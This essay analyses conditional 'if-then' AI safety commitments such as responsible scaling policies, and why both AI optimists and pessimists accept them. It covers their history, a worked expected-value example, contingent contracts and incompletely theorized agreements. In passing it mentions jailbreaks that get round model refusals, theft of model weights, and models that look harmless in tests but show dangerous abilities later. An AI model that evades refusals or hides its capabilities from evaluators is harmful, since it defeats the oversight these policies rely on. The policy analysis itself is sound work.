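# Why conditional AI safety commitments appeal to both optimists and pessimists

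## What a conditional safety commitment is and who disagrees about AI risk

A conditional safety commitment, or if-then commitment, is a promise about AI models that do not exist yet. A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if one of its models proves to have a certain dangerous ability. Until the safeguards are in place, it will hold the model back or stop building stronger ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable models, published such policies between September 2023 and May 2024. A regulator could impose the same kind of rule by law.

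The people who devised these policies wanted support from both sides of a bitter argument. Some people think AI could cause a catastrophe within years, perhaps even human extinction. Others think such talk is fantasy, or at least decades early. Both sides can sign the same rule because it commits them to a response if the danger appears, without requiring them to predict whether it will. How well this explanation holds up depends on what the rule contains and on what exactly the two sides dispute.

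### The parts of a commitment

Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, worked through one such promise in detail, using the example of chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make such a weapon. He cites an estimate from congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus from its published genome, and very few of them would want to do harm with it. A model that could coach a novice through the work, as a human expert might over chat, would make that knowledge available to anyone who wanted it.

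The capability threshold in the example, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is the point at which a model could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he describes this person as probably having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A substantial chance means, for instance, more than 10 percent. He doesn't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic, but he offers past pandemics as a reference point, including Covid-19, which caused an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths.

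Nobody can measure an ability like that directly, so the developer also needs a trigger, an observable event that brings the promise into force. The trigger is usually the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can do something that could enable severe harm. The ideal test would give novices the model and see whether they managed to build and release a weapon, but nobody could responsibly run it. Testers can approximate it with laboratory tasks on a harmless pathogen, or quiz the model on biology and chemistry. A poor quiz score is decent evidence that the model is far from the threshold, but a good score is much weaker evidence that the model has reached it, because answering questions is easier than guiding a project.

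For that reason, developers try to set the trigger somewhat below the threshold. Anthropic's first policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better methods) and aimed for a sixfold margin between the level at which the tests would trigger a warning and the level of real concern. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin and that its techniques could not yet predict such margins with confidence.

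In Karnofsky's example, a developer whose model crosses the threshold must have two safeguards in place. It may release the model only in a form that reliably prevents a determined person from getting weapons advice from it. It may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. The developer needs both safeguards. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get round the refusals, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

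The last part is delay if the developer cannot provide the safeguards. It should not release the model or even keep it, which in practice probably means halting further development once warning signs appear. Such a halt is a conditional pause. Unlike the moratorium some campaigners want, which would start now and apply to everyone, it starts only when the stated condition is met, and a developer whose safeguards are ready in time never has to stop.

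*Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which the testing group METR published in September 2023 under its earlier name, ARC Evals, divides the subject in much the same way and adds accountability: outsiders should be able to check that the developer is keeping its promise, and the developer should not change the promise in a rushed or opaque way.

### What the two sides disagree about

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) recalled an early slogan for the hypotheses he and his colleagues were investigating at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." A person can accept some of these hypotheses and reject others. The disputes that matter for conditional commitments are slightly different. They concern whether and when dangerous capabilities will arrive, how much harm they would do, whether safeguards will work,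 and what would be lost by delaying.

People disagree most visibly about whether the dangers will come at all. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, described one group who find the risks he worries about "far off, farfetched or ridiculous". A reader commented that fear of human-level AI depends on successive leaps of faith, and compared it to spending two percent of world output on an asteroid that no telescope has detected. There are similar doubts about existing models. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* (2026) reported criticism that Anthropic had overstated what its systems could do.

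Two people can agree about what a future model will be able to do and still differ by thirty years on when it will arrive. In 2023 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that rapidly and radically changes the world, at more than 10 percent within a few years. ARC Evals had in mind readers who thought it was too early to worry and wanted developers to keep building more advanced systems to understand the threat. Timing matters because some preparations are slow. Karnofsky thought adequate information security alone could take years to build.

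The harm a capability would do depends on the rest of the world as well as on the model. Karnofsky concedes that tight enough controls on materials and technologies such as DNA synthesis might leave even a well-advised novice unable to make a weapon. He wrote in 2023 that some people consider the risks real and near but fairly small, and care more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries. He put the chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend, would end up running the world at "between 10-90%" if developers built it soon and on roughly the current path. That range is so wide that it is barely an estimate, and he stood behind only the lower bound.

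Karnofsky described people who expect progress in security and alignment (the work of making AI systems act as intended) to keep up with the danger, partly because more advanced models make better subjects for alignment research. He disagreed, because he thought it unrealistic to expect sufficient protection in time if transformative AI came within a few years, and even decades might not be enough. The same question divides opinion about particular companies. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks the problems are hard but within reach of the company's methods, while things look grim for everyone to someone who thinks the problems are well beyond those methods.

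People also disagree about the risks of waiting. Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, opposed a pause on two independent grounds: the world probably could not establish one that worked, and if it did, enforcing it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. On the second ground, delay is itself an existential risk. Karnofsky had a narrower worry, about partial pauses. A ban on large training runs that did not also restrict chip production and better algorithms could end in a burst of progress faster than if nobody had paused.

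### Who the camps are

Pessimists think an AI catastrophe is fairly likely, and often that it will come soon, unless somebody takes strong action. They usually believe that dangerous capabilities are coming and that safeguards are behind. Optimists think catastrophic risk is remote, small or manageable, but they have little else in common. Risk skeptics doubt that AI poses the dangers claimed for it, while other optimists may accept the dangers but trust engineers to contain them. Accelerationists consider faster AI development desirable in itself and oppose measures that slow it, so they tend to weigh the harm from delay above everything else.

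People often hold a mix of optimistic and pessimistic views. By default, Karnofsky favours scientific progress and assumes that worries about it are overblown, but he makes exceptions for AI and for biology that could yield advanced weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is even harder to classify. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called the risks serious and said that people could make them very small with the right choices. He considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", citing AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would develop powerful AI first, but he wants the industry to slow down. He is therefore somewhat pessimistic about what AI could do, optimistic about safeguards, and in favour of short delays but not long ones.

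A conditional commitment addresses only some of these disputes. The "if" lets people postpone the argument over whether and when a capability will arrive. Karnofsky claimed little more than this when he argued that adopters need not agree that major risks are imminent, only that certain situations would call for certain safeguards. To write the "then", however, they must agree at least roughly on how bad the capability would be, what would contain it and how long a delay would be justified. Someone who expects the capability next year but thinks it would do little damage has a reason to refuse even if everyone agrees on the timing.

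### How the idea spread

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, and ARC Evals set out the general idea a week later. Anthropic called its document a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a name that came to be used for other companies' policies too. In the AI industry, "scaling" means making AI systems more capable. The document grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in some detail and deliberately left the higher levels mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models they would apply to.

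OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It graded risks from "low" to "critical" and allowed the release only of models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. Models that still scored "critical" could not be developed further. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At that stage, the framework set clear conditions by naming critical capability levels, but it left the company to decide case by case which safeguards each level required.

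Also in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to produce frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The companies included Meta, Mistral and xAI, all prominent in releasing model weights to the public. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company would choose its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors", including governments where appropriate.

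*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven companies besides Anthropic that had adopted similar frameworks, which it describes as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025. On 24 February 2026, before the analysis appeared, it rewrote its policy and dropped its commitment to pause whenever it could not provide the required safeguards. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists smaller revisions since then, the latest being version 3.4 of 8 July. One of these revisions spelled out that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

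*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights and improve alignment. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. The company paused at its own discretion, with no stated trigger, so this was not the kind of pause the 2023 policy had promised.

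### Karnofsky's part in it

Karnofsky was involved in nearly every stage of this history, and he has a stake in it. METR credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content of RSPs, and thanked Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes a somewhat larger role for himself, writing that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the basic idea. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, and in his 2023 and 2024 essays he disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* that he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its RSP. He later led the 2026 rewrite. Anthropic's shares have traded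 on the Nasdaq since November 2026. They rose about 7 percent at the opening after the news of the training delay, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

A commenter on *We're Not Ready* asked Karnofsky, more or less, whether a conditional pause suits AI companies better than an immediate one because they can keep building in the meantime. But he had written in the essay that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause now, with a pause that was backed by regulation and covered work on better chips. That would be an odd thing to publish if he were guarding an investment in two AI companies. His account of what the policies were meant to do is first-hand and valuable, but his judgment that Anthropic was right to drop the pause commitment deserves more caution, since he had pushed for that change for about a year.

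## How one commitment can suit people with opposite forecasts

The designers of conditional commitments thought people with opposite forecasts could accept the same rule because each side would expect a different result from it. The argument is simple and mostly sound, but it depends on assumptions that are easy to miss until someone quantifies them.

### The designers' argument

METR argued in 2023, under the heading "broad appeal", that letting test results decide whether a developer may continue could suit both people who think AI could be extremely dangerous and want something like a moratorium, and people who think it is too early to worry. The developer stops if the tests reveal dangerous capabilities and continues if they don't, so each group gets the outcome it wants if its forecast is right. METR added the condition that the evaluations have to be accurate enough.

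The original post called RSPs "a pragmatic middle ground" and proposed measuring capabilities instead of arguing about how likely the dangers were. METR dropped that phrase in October 2023, after some readers worried that METR would seem to be offering conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, even if the world could achieve an immediate one globally and reliably. "Broad appeal" is also more accurate, because "middle ground" implies that each side has given something up. Someone who is sure that a capability isn't coming gives up almost nothing by promising to respond to it.

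A year later, Karnofsky suggested that his sample commitment on chemical and biological weapons could be "an appealing compromise" between people who think the capability could emerge imminently and people who think it will take a very long time, if it comes at all. The first group might expect the commitment to lead to important safeguards soon, while the second might expect it to require little beyond running evaluations.

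Karnofsky took the name "if-then commitments" from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which urged major AI companies to promptly lay out what they would do if they found "red-line" capabilities in their systems. The paper presented these promises as a stopgap until regulation was complete. It also called for governments to be ready to halt development in response to worrying capabilities, so the conditional form was meant for governments as well as companies.

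The rule can also help a single person who doesn't trust their own forecast. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive said that AI's general improvement was predictable but that it was very hard to tell when a model would acquire a particular skill, including a dangerous one. He asked his audience to imagine a car industry in which any new model might unexpectedly develop a new power, such as a rocket boost. A carmaker would want to test each model and know beforehand what it would do about the rockets, and it could do both without a good estimate of when they would appear.

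By 2024 the idea had support from researchers who wanted strong evidence before any far-reaching regulation. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) proposed a "blueprint" that would match conditions, such as specific capabilities or demonstrated harms, to candidate policy responses. They argued that people who disagreed about how much AI raised the chance of large-scale cyberattacks could still make progress on what to do about them. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, likened the approach to if-then commitments and called it "worldview-agnostic". If the dangerous capabilities never appear, the conditions are never met and development continues. In the meantime, a company only has to make a plan and test its models regularly.

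Transformer also argued against waiting for the evidence before debating what to do. If legislators started work only after a model crossed a threshold, and then took another 24 months, the law might come too late. Agreeing on the response in advance could save that time, and optimists give up little by agreeing if the response is never needed.

If-then commitments are still in use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as a key part of developers' safety frameworks, which commonly require a capability evaluation first and then an assessment of the remaining risk once safeguards are in place. An optimist can therefore still expect the frameworks, as written, to require the tests and perhaps nothing else.

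### The parallel with contingent contracts

Business negotiators use a similar device, the contingent contract, which leaves the final terms open until an uncertain event has taken place. *Betting on the Future* (Bazerman and Gillespie, 1999) recommends it for deals that would otherwise collapse because the two parties expect different things to happen and each is too confident, or too suspicious of the other, to give way. One example is a chief executive's contract that ties pay to the share price. The parties' disagreement helps them reach a deal, because each accepts terms that look good on its own forecast.

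The Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen*, a guide from Harvard, gives the example of a builder who says he can add a room in two months and a customer who doubts it. They could agree on a 5 percent bonus if he finishes on time and a 5 percent penalty if he doesn't. To add some numbers, suppose the job costs $100,000, the builder is 90 percent sure of finishing on time, and the customer puts his chances at 30 percent. The builder expects to gain $4,000 on average from the clause, and the customer expects to gain $2,000. Both are happy to sign, even though the clause only moves money between them and they can't both come out ahead.

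Contingent contracts also test sincerity. A builder who knows he will be late has good reason to refuse a penalty for lateness. By the same logic, a company that says its models are nowhere near being able to help with weapons should lose little by promising strict safeguards in case they ever are. Transformer applied this test to people who call for "evidence-based" AI policy and suggested that those who won't name any evidence that would change their minds may want no regulation at all. The suspicion is fair, but a refusal hardly proves it, since someone could honestly refuse because they distrust the tests or think the promised response wouldn't be worthwhile.

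Optimists and pessimists can agree on a conditional safety commitment because both would want the safeguards if the capability appeared. The builder and the customer, by contrast, are betting against each other, and their contract exists only because their forecasts differ. An AI optimist who turns out to be right collects nothing from the pessimists and merely avoids the expense of the safeguards. The two sides are like a couple who disagree about how likely their house is to catch fire but agree to leave when the smoke alarm goes off. If one of them thought that a fire would do no harm, or that the alarm was useless, that belief would be a bigger obstacle to agreement than their different forecasts.

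Both devices need an event that the parties can recognise when it happens. A reader of the Harvard guide described charging a builder $250 for every day he was late finishing a nursery. The contract included exact plans, and an independent inspector decided whether the work was complete. Conditional safety commitments had much weaker checks when Karnofsky wrote about them in 2024, with little oversight or enforcement from outside the companies. The guide also includes a warning from Guhan Subramanian, a Harvard professor of business and law, that the other party may know something you don't. A developer usually knows far more about its models than the people relying on its promise. Some risks don't produce a recognisable event, and Karnofsky thought if-then commitments were a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents.

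Opposite forecasts make such a deal possible, but people still have to work out the terms, and even in business they often miss the chance. Bazerman and Gillespie complained that negotiators ignored contingent contracts or rejected them out of hand. Kray, Lind and Thompson argued that people are most likely to make these contracts when they explore their differences thoroughly, and less likely when their concern for the relationship and their accountability are out of balance.

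### A worked example

A small calculation makes the argument easier to check. The numbers are made up for illustration, and all gains and losses are in the same arbitrary units.

- *p* is the chance that the dangerous capability arrives. The optimist puts it at 0.02 and the pessimist at 0.5.
- *C* = 10 is the cost of the safeguards, including any delay.
- *L* = 100 is the harm that the safeguards avert if the capability arrives and they work.
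- *m* = 0.5 is the cost of testing, which the developer pays whatever happens.
- *d* = 0.8 is the chance that the trigger fires in time and the safeguards then work.

Suppose first that the developer must put the safeguards in place now, whatever the tests find. For simplicity, assume that safeguards adopted this early always work. Their net value is then *pL* − *C*, which is 2 − 10 = −8 for the optimist and 50 − 10 = +40 for the pessimist, so the optimist will oppose this rule and the pessimist will support it.

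Under a conditional rule, the developer pays for tests now and for safeguards only if the capability arrives. The rule is worth *pdL* − *m* − *pC*, which is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.9 for the optimist and 40 − 0.5 − 5 = +34.5 for the pessimist. Both prefer it to doing nothing, which is worth zero. The pessimist would still rather have safeguards now and gives up 5.5 units by accepting the conditional rule, but that is a worthwhile compromise if the optimist can block the stricter rule.

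The same formula can be written as *p*(*dL* − *C*) − *m*. The part in brackets is the value of the promised response once the capability arrives, which with these numbers is 80 − 10 = 70. A person's forecast, *p*, only scales this value up or down. A pessimist likes the rule far more than an optimist does, but both like it as long as the response is worth having and the burden of testing is small.

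Someone has to pay for the tests, so the rule isn't worthwhile if *p* is too small. The break-even point is *m*/(*dL* − *C*), or about 0.7 percent, while safeguards now would be worth their cost only if *p* were at least 10 percent. The conditional form therefore wins over everyone whose estimate falls between 0.7 and 10 percent. That is a lot of people, but someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand will still refuse. Drawing up the policy also takes time. Amodei told the 2023 summit that he had spent 10 to 20 percent of his time for three months on Anthropic's policy, and that one of his co-founders had spent half of theirs.

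With these numbers, the conditional rule becomes second best for anyone who puts *p* above about 32 percent. They would rather have safeguards now, because the money saved in the cases where nothing happens no longer makes up for the risk of a late trigger or a failed safeguard. Someone whose *p* rises from 10 to 90 percent would stop favouring the conditional rule and start demanding safeguards now. Amodei made a similar shift in June 2026. He wrote that evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable" in the previous few months, and that policies meant to preserve options or prepare a fast reaction were not enough. His examples were transparency laws, chip export controls and collecting data on jobs, rather than company policies, but the same logic applies to company policies.

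### Where the agreement breaks

The conditional rule neutralizes most of the disagreement about *p*. It does nothing to settle disagreements about whether the response will come in time and work, how much harm it would avert, or how often the tests will be wrong. Changing one assumption at a time gives these values for the rule:

| Assumption | Optimist (*p* = 0.02) | Pessimist (*p* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
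| As in the example | +0.9 | +34.5 |
| The response rarely comes in time and works (*d* = 0.1) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| The safeguards avert little harm (*L* = 10) | −0.54 | −1.5 |
| False alarms in 10% of cases where the capability is absent | −0.08 | +34.0 |

The agreement ends if the pessimist believes the second line or the optimist believes the third or fourth, even if the other person does not.

A pessimist who sets *d* at 0.1 expects the safeguards to avert 10 units of harm if the capability arrives, which equals their cost. The rule is then worth −0.5 whatever the value of *p*, because only the cost of testing remains. If the response were certain to come in time and work, the pessimist would prefer the conditional rule even to safeguards now, by 44.5 to 40, because it saves the cost of safeguards in the half of cases where the capability never arrives.

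The value of *d* reflects two doubts. The first is that the trigger may fire too late or not at all. Karnofsky notes that a model that looks harmless in testing might show a dangerous ability with different prompts, further training or better tools. The second is that the safeguards may fail once in place. If a timely trigger and effective safeguards each have a 90 percent chance, *d* is only about 0.8.

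People who are equally worried about AI can disagree widely about how much these commitments would reduce the risk. Paul Christiano, one of the originators of RSPs, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that a very good policy, well implemented, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. He thought it more than 90 percent likely that the threshold Anthropic had proposed would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. He worried more that people would notice the danger but fail to manage it. A commenter called the tenfold claim "wild", because so much depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, and because even near-perfect tests might lead to a pause of only a few years. After some discussion, the commenter raised their own estimate of the reduction from about 1.15-fold to about 1.25-fold.

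Christiano's tenfold cut would avert 90 percent of the harm, or a *d* of roughly 0.9 in the example. The commenter's 1.25-fold cut would avert 20 percent, for a *d* of 0.2. With the pessimist's other numbers, the rule is worth 39.5 on Christiano's estimate and 4.5 on the commenter's, so both should still prefer it to no rule. But Christiano was imagining international coordination to regulate AI, and voluntary policies at a few companies would presumably avert less harm.

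A pessimist might also think that accepting a conditional rule means giving up the chance of a stricter one, so having no rule may be the wrong comparison. With *d* at 0.8, they should hold out only if they think refusing gives them better than an 86 percent chance of getting safeguards now. With *d* at 0.2, a chance of just over 11 percent is enough. Someone with little faith in triggers can therefore reasonably reject a conditional rule even if they consider it better than nothing.

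Disagreement about harm mainly reduces the rule's appeal to the optimist. If the optimist thinks the safeguards would avert only 10 units of harm, the rule is worth 0.16 − 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.54. Evidence that the capability is coming lowers that value further, because the optimist now expects the rule to require safeguards whose burden exceeds their benefit. At a *p* of 1, the rule would be worth −2.5.

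Karnofsky allows for this objection. He writes that whether the commitment's benefits outweigh its harms depends on which weapons count as catastrophic and how much risk they pose. He then provisionally assumes a version whose benefits do outweigh its harms, which is the very point a committed risk skeptic disputes. He also recognises that some responses have greater downsides than others. Publishing a model's weights can bring large benefits, and he thinks some catastrophic risks might justify tighter controls on a company's private models without justifying a ban on open release.

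Bommasani and colleagues were more hopeful, and thought a blueprint could help people work toward consensus even when they disagree about both how capabilities will develop and how to address the risks. A conditional rule works well when people disagree about capabilities, but disagreement about how to address a risk makes the "then" harder to write. Bommasani and colleagues also proposed counting only marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds to that of existing tools such as search engines, which could itself lower *L* a lot.

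False alarms matter far more to the optimist than to the pessimist. If the trigger fires in 10 percent of the cases where the capability is absent, the optimist expects to lose another 0.98 units on unnecessary safeguards, because they put the chance of absence at 98 percent. That turns their expected gain of 0.9 units into a loss of 0.08. The pessimist expects to lose only 0.5 units, which makes little difference to them.

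Karnofsky points out that a model may set off a false alarm because it has memorised the answers to similar questions and so looks more capable than it is. The margin that developers try to leave below the threshold also makes false alarms more likely. METR wanted tests that would catch early warnings without constant false alarms, but admitted that nobody could be sure of building them. The worry persists among people who build AI. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided over red lines, thresholds that would trigger a large response from developers or governments. One participant warned that "setting red lines too early could handicap beneficial development", while a former researcher at a leading lab called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

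It can be hard to tell afterwards whether an alarm was false. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that more than nine months later, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. An optimist can see the safeguards as money spent on a danger that never appeared, and a pessimist as ordinary prudence.

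Preparation creates the same problem as false alarms. A developer that waits for the trigger before starting on slow work such as security will probably be late. Amodei said in 2023 that several of Anthropic's teams had "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. Karnofsky counts this kind of planning as a benefit of the commitments, and for a pessimist it is. But if the developer has to spend even a tenth of the cost of the safeguards in advance, the rule is worth −0.08 to the optimist, the same as with the false alarms. The bargain attracted the optimist because the developer could expect to pay for little beyond tests, but a developer that takes the commitment seriously has to pay for preparation as well.

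An earlier trigger could reassure the pessimist, but it would probably go off more often by mistake. Suppose it raises *d* from 0.8 to 0.9 and the rate of false alarms from zero to 20 percent. The rule's value then rises from 34.5 to 38.5 for the pessimist and falls from +0.9 to −0.86 for the optimist. In his exchange with the commenter, Christiano suggested a standard that would identify at least 90 percent of unsafe systems. The commenter thought 90 percent was too low, but added that a higher standard would require a longer pause.

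## Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

Lawyers had a theory of such agreements long before AI companies started making them. Cass Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), a Harvard Law Review article, explains how people who disagree about almost everything fundamental can still run a legal system, mostly by leaving the fundamentals out of what they agree on.

### Sunstein's two kinds of agreement

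Three judges might all find for a tenant because the landlord gave less notice than the lease required. One may think contracts bind people because promises do, another because enforcing contracts makes society richer, and the third may never have thought much about it. They agree on the result and on what Sunstein calls a relatively narrow or low-level explanation for it, so their opinion will discuss the notice period and leave out the general theory. If they disagree about an abstraction, they look for something more particular that they can all accept. People in a quarrel are usually advised to do the reverse and go back to the principles they share.

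John Stuart Mill noticed that people with different ultimate standards often agree about "secondary ends", and agree far more than their quarrels over the great questions would suggest. Sunstein opens his Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, with Mill's passage and extends the idea from law to much of social life, including democratic discussion.

Judges have practical reasons to work like this. A court with several members has to produce one judgment, often quickly and on a subject that none of them has mastered. A judge who announces a grand theory to settle a small case may also commit later courts to consequences that nobody has thought through. And the losing side loses less when the court rejects its claim without declaring its whole worldview mistaken. Similarly, legislators need a majority for a bill's wording but not for any particular philosophy. In one of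 Sunstein's examples, people can vote for the same law protecting endangered species because they think people have duties to nature itself, want stable ecosystems, or hope that an obscure plant or animal will yield a medicine.

Sunstein credits these agreements with promoting social stability and helping very different people show each other respect, but he doesn't think they are always good. People can agree on a result and all be wrong, and they are less likely to find the mistake if nobody has to defend a theory. A court that decides one narrow case after another may treat similar people differently without noticing. Sometimes only the more ambitious kind of argument that the participants have been avoiding can expose an injustice they all take for granted.

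People can also agree on an abstraction but disagree about what it means in practice. Nearly all Americans accept that the law should treat people equally, but they have fought for decades over whether equality permits affirmative action or forbids it. Sunstein calls this an incompletely specified agreement, though *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) describes both agreement on abstractions and agreement on particulars as incompletely theorized. In his account, agreement on abstractions such as freedom of speech makes it possible to write a constitution, and agreement on particular doctrines and practices makes it possible to live under one. The drafters of an abstract clause leave the harder question of what it requires to those who apply it.

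### The idea applied to AI policy

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas brought Sunstein's idea to AI policy in 2021, two years before the first responsible scaling policy. They applied it to a different split, between researchers concerned with existing harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and researchers concerned with the possible dangers of far more capable systems. They suspected that people exaggerated this split, but thought that even an imagined one could do damage if policymakers came to see the field as a set of quarrelling interest groups. Their cautionary example was nanotechnology, where a public dispute in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left people with a lasting caricature of the field. They contrasted it with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists set shared standards for recombinant DNA research, and with the experts whose united opposition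 to missile defences helped bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

Stix and Maas thought an incompletely theorized agreement was suitable when the underlying disagreement looks intractable and the parties share an urgent practical problem. A disagreement can look intractable because nobody expects to settle it soon or because there is too little time to argue it through. It can stem from scientific uncertainty as well as moral differences, especially when nobody yet knows where to find the information that would settle the question. This matters for AI because much of the dispute is about what future models will do.

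They proposed four areas for cooperation. Both groups might support norms of caution about publishing research that others could misuse, one because it feared crime and disinformation, the other because it feared that dangerous systems would eventually be developed openly. Both might support international rules on military AI, on which they had already worked together for years. Policies against AI-enabled disinformation would serve both, since a society that can't tell what is true will handle any AI problem badly. Finally, both might support protecting people from opaque systems that shape what they see and believe. One group worried about current surveillance and manipulation, and the other worried that a generation or faction might use such tools to lock in its values permanently.

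Stix and Maas warned that people who haven't examined their disagreement may not know where their agreement ends, and that it could break down suddenly over a new question. They might also settle too early on one policy when further discussion would have led both sides to prefer another. For that reason, Stix and Maas regarded these agreements as a stopgap. They also admitted that anyone who proposes one assumes that the problem is urgent and the argument intractable, and that others might deny both.

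Their last warning is the most relevant to conditional commitments. Careless drafters may end up with a vague principle, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", when they needed something like a certification scheme with named safety tests. Stix and Maas thought people would then give up open debate about their principles without getting a policy in return.

The people they hoped to unite all thought that AI needed careful handling. A conditional commitment also has to win over some people who doubt that AI needs much care, so its success depends even more on how it is drafted.

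### Whether a commitment settles a measure or only a principle

Karnofsky's sample commitment on chemical and biological weapons comes fairly close to what Sunstein described. The commitment specifies the attacker and the unacceptable chance of success in some detail, and it names two safeguards. Pessimists, optimists, and an official who worries about terrorism but has no opinion on superintelligence can all sign it without having to persuade one another.

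The Seoul promises of 2024 were much closer to an incompletely specified agreement, because each company would choose its own thresholds. In effect, the companies agreed that dangerous models need adequate safeguards, which almost nobody disputes. They still had to decide which models were dangerous and which safeguards were adequate.

One policy can contain both kinds of agreement. Anthropic's first RSP gave readers a reasonably concrete measure to accept or reject for models not much stronger than those of the day. For the far more capable models that many pessimists feared most, it left the safety levels largely undefined and offered little more than a promise to work out the measure in time. A reader could accept every threshold in Google DeepMind's first framework without knowing what would happen when a model crossed one.

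Even Karnofsky's example defines the danger more precisely than the remedy. The developer must "reliably" prevent determined people from getting weapons advice, and theft of the weights must be "highly unlikely". People will interpret these terms according to the reasons they left unstated. Someone who thinks a stolen model could lead to millions of deaths will want stronger security than someone who thinks it would hardly help a terrorist.

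Sunstein suggests resolving disputes over abstractions by turning to particulars, but this is harder for an AI developer than for a judge. A judge in a tenancy dispute can look at the lease and the date of the notice. Someone writing a commitment about a model that won't exist for three years has no equivalent facts, and a detailed rule written too early could be wrong. Some of the vagueness in these policies therefore reflects real uncertainty. But it also means that the drafters have to fill in the details later, when they may know far more about what those details would require them to give up.

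Another difference is that Sunstein's judges disagree about why a result is right but all want it now, whereas the parties to a conditional commitment disagree mainly about whether it will ever be triggered. Suppose one optimist signs because they expect never to have to implement the safeguards, and another because they would want those safeguards if the capability appeared. Their signatures look the same, but if the commitment is triggered, the first optimist loses their reason for supporting it just when it needs support, while the second optimist's reason still holds.

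A concrete measure can still last a long time without anyone settling the underlying argument. Congress passed the US Endangered Species Act in 1973 almost without opposition. Five years later, the Supreme Court held that the Act barred the completion of the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, because the dam threatened the snail darter, a fish about three inches long. Many of the law's supporters had not imagined that it would have such consequences. Congress created a committee with the power to grant exemptions, and when the committee refused one for the dam, Congress exempted it anyway in 1979. The Act survived mostly intact, and nobody had to establish whether species matter for their own sake or for their usefulness to people. But the exemption is a fair warning that an agreement on AI could also be weakened when it has effects its makers did not foresee.

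When parties agree only on a principle, their deeper dispute returns at the first hard case, because they can't apply the principle without taking sides. Diplomats sometimes write such agreements on purpose and call this constructive ambiguity. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Byers, 2004) examined one example, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq, which looks uncomfortably like an if-then commitment. All fifteen members voted for it on 8 November 2002, and many people saw the vote as a sign of new unity. The Council declared that Iraq was in "material breach" of earlier resolutions, strengthened the weapons inspectors' powers, and warned of "serious consequences" if Iraq continued to violate its obligations.

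The resolution thus had a trigger and a response of sorts, but the members had not settled who would decide that Iraq had failed again, or whether the consequences could include war without another vote. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 on their reading of the text, over the objections of France and Russia, which read it differently. The ambiguity helped produce the vote, since a clearer text might have failed to pass, but it left unsettled what the vote permitted. *Still agreeing to disagree* (Byers, 2021) returned to the resolution as a central case of the Council's deliberate use of contradictions and imprecise wording on the use of force.

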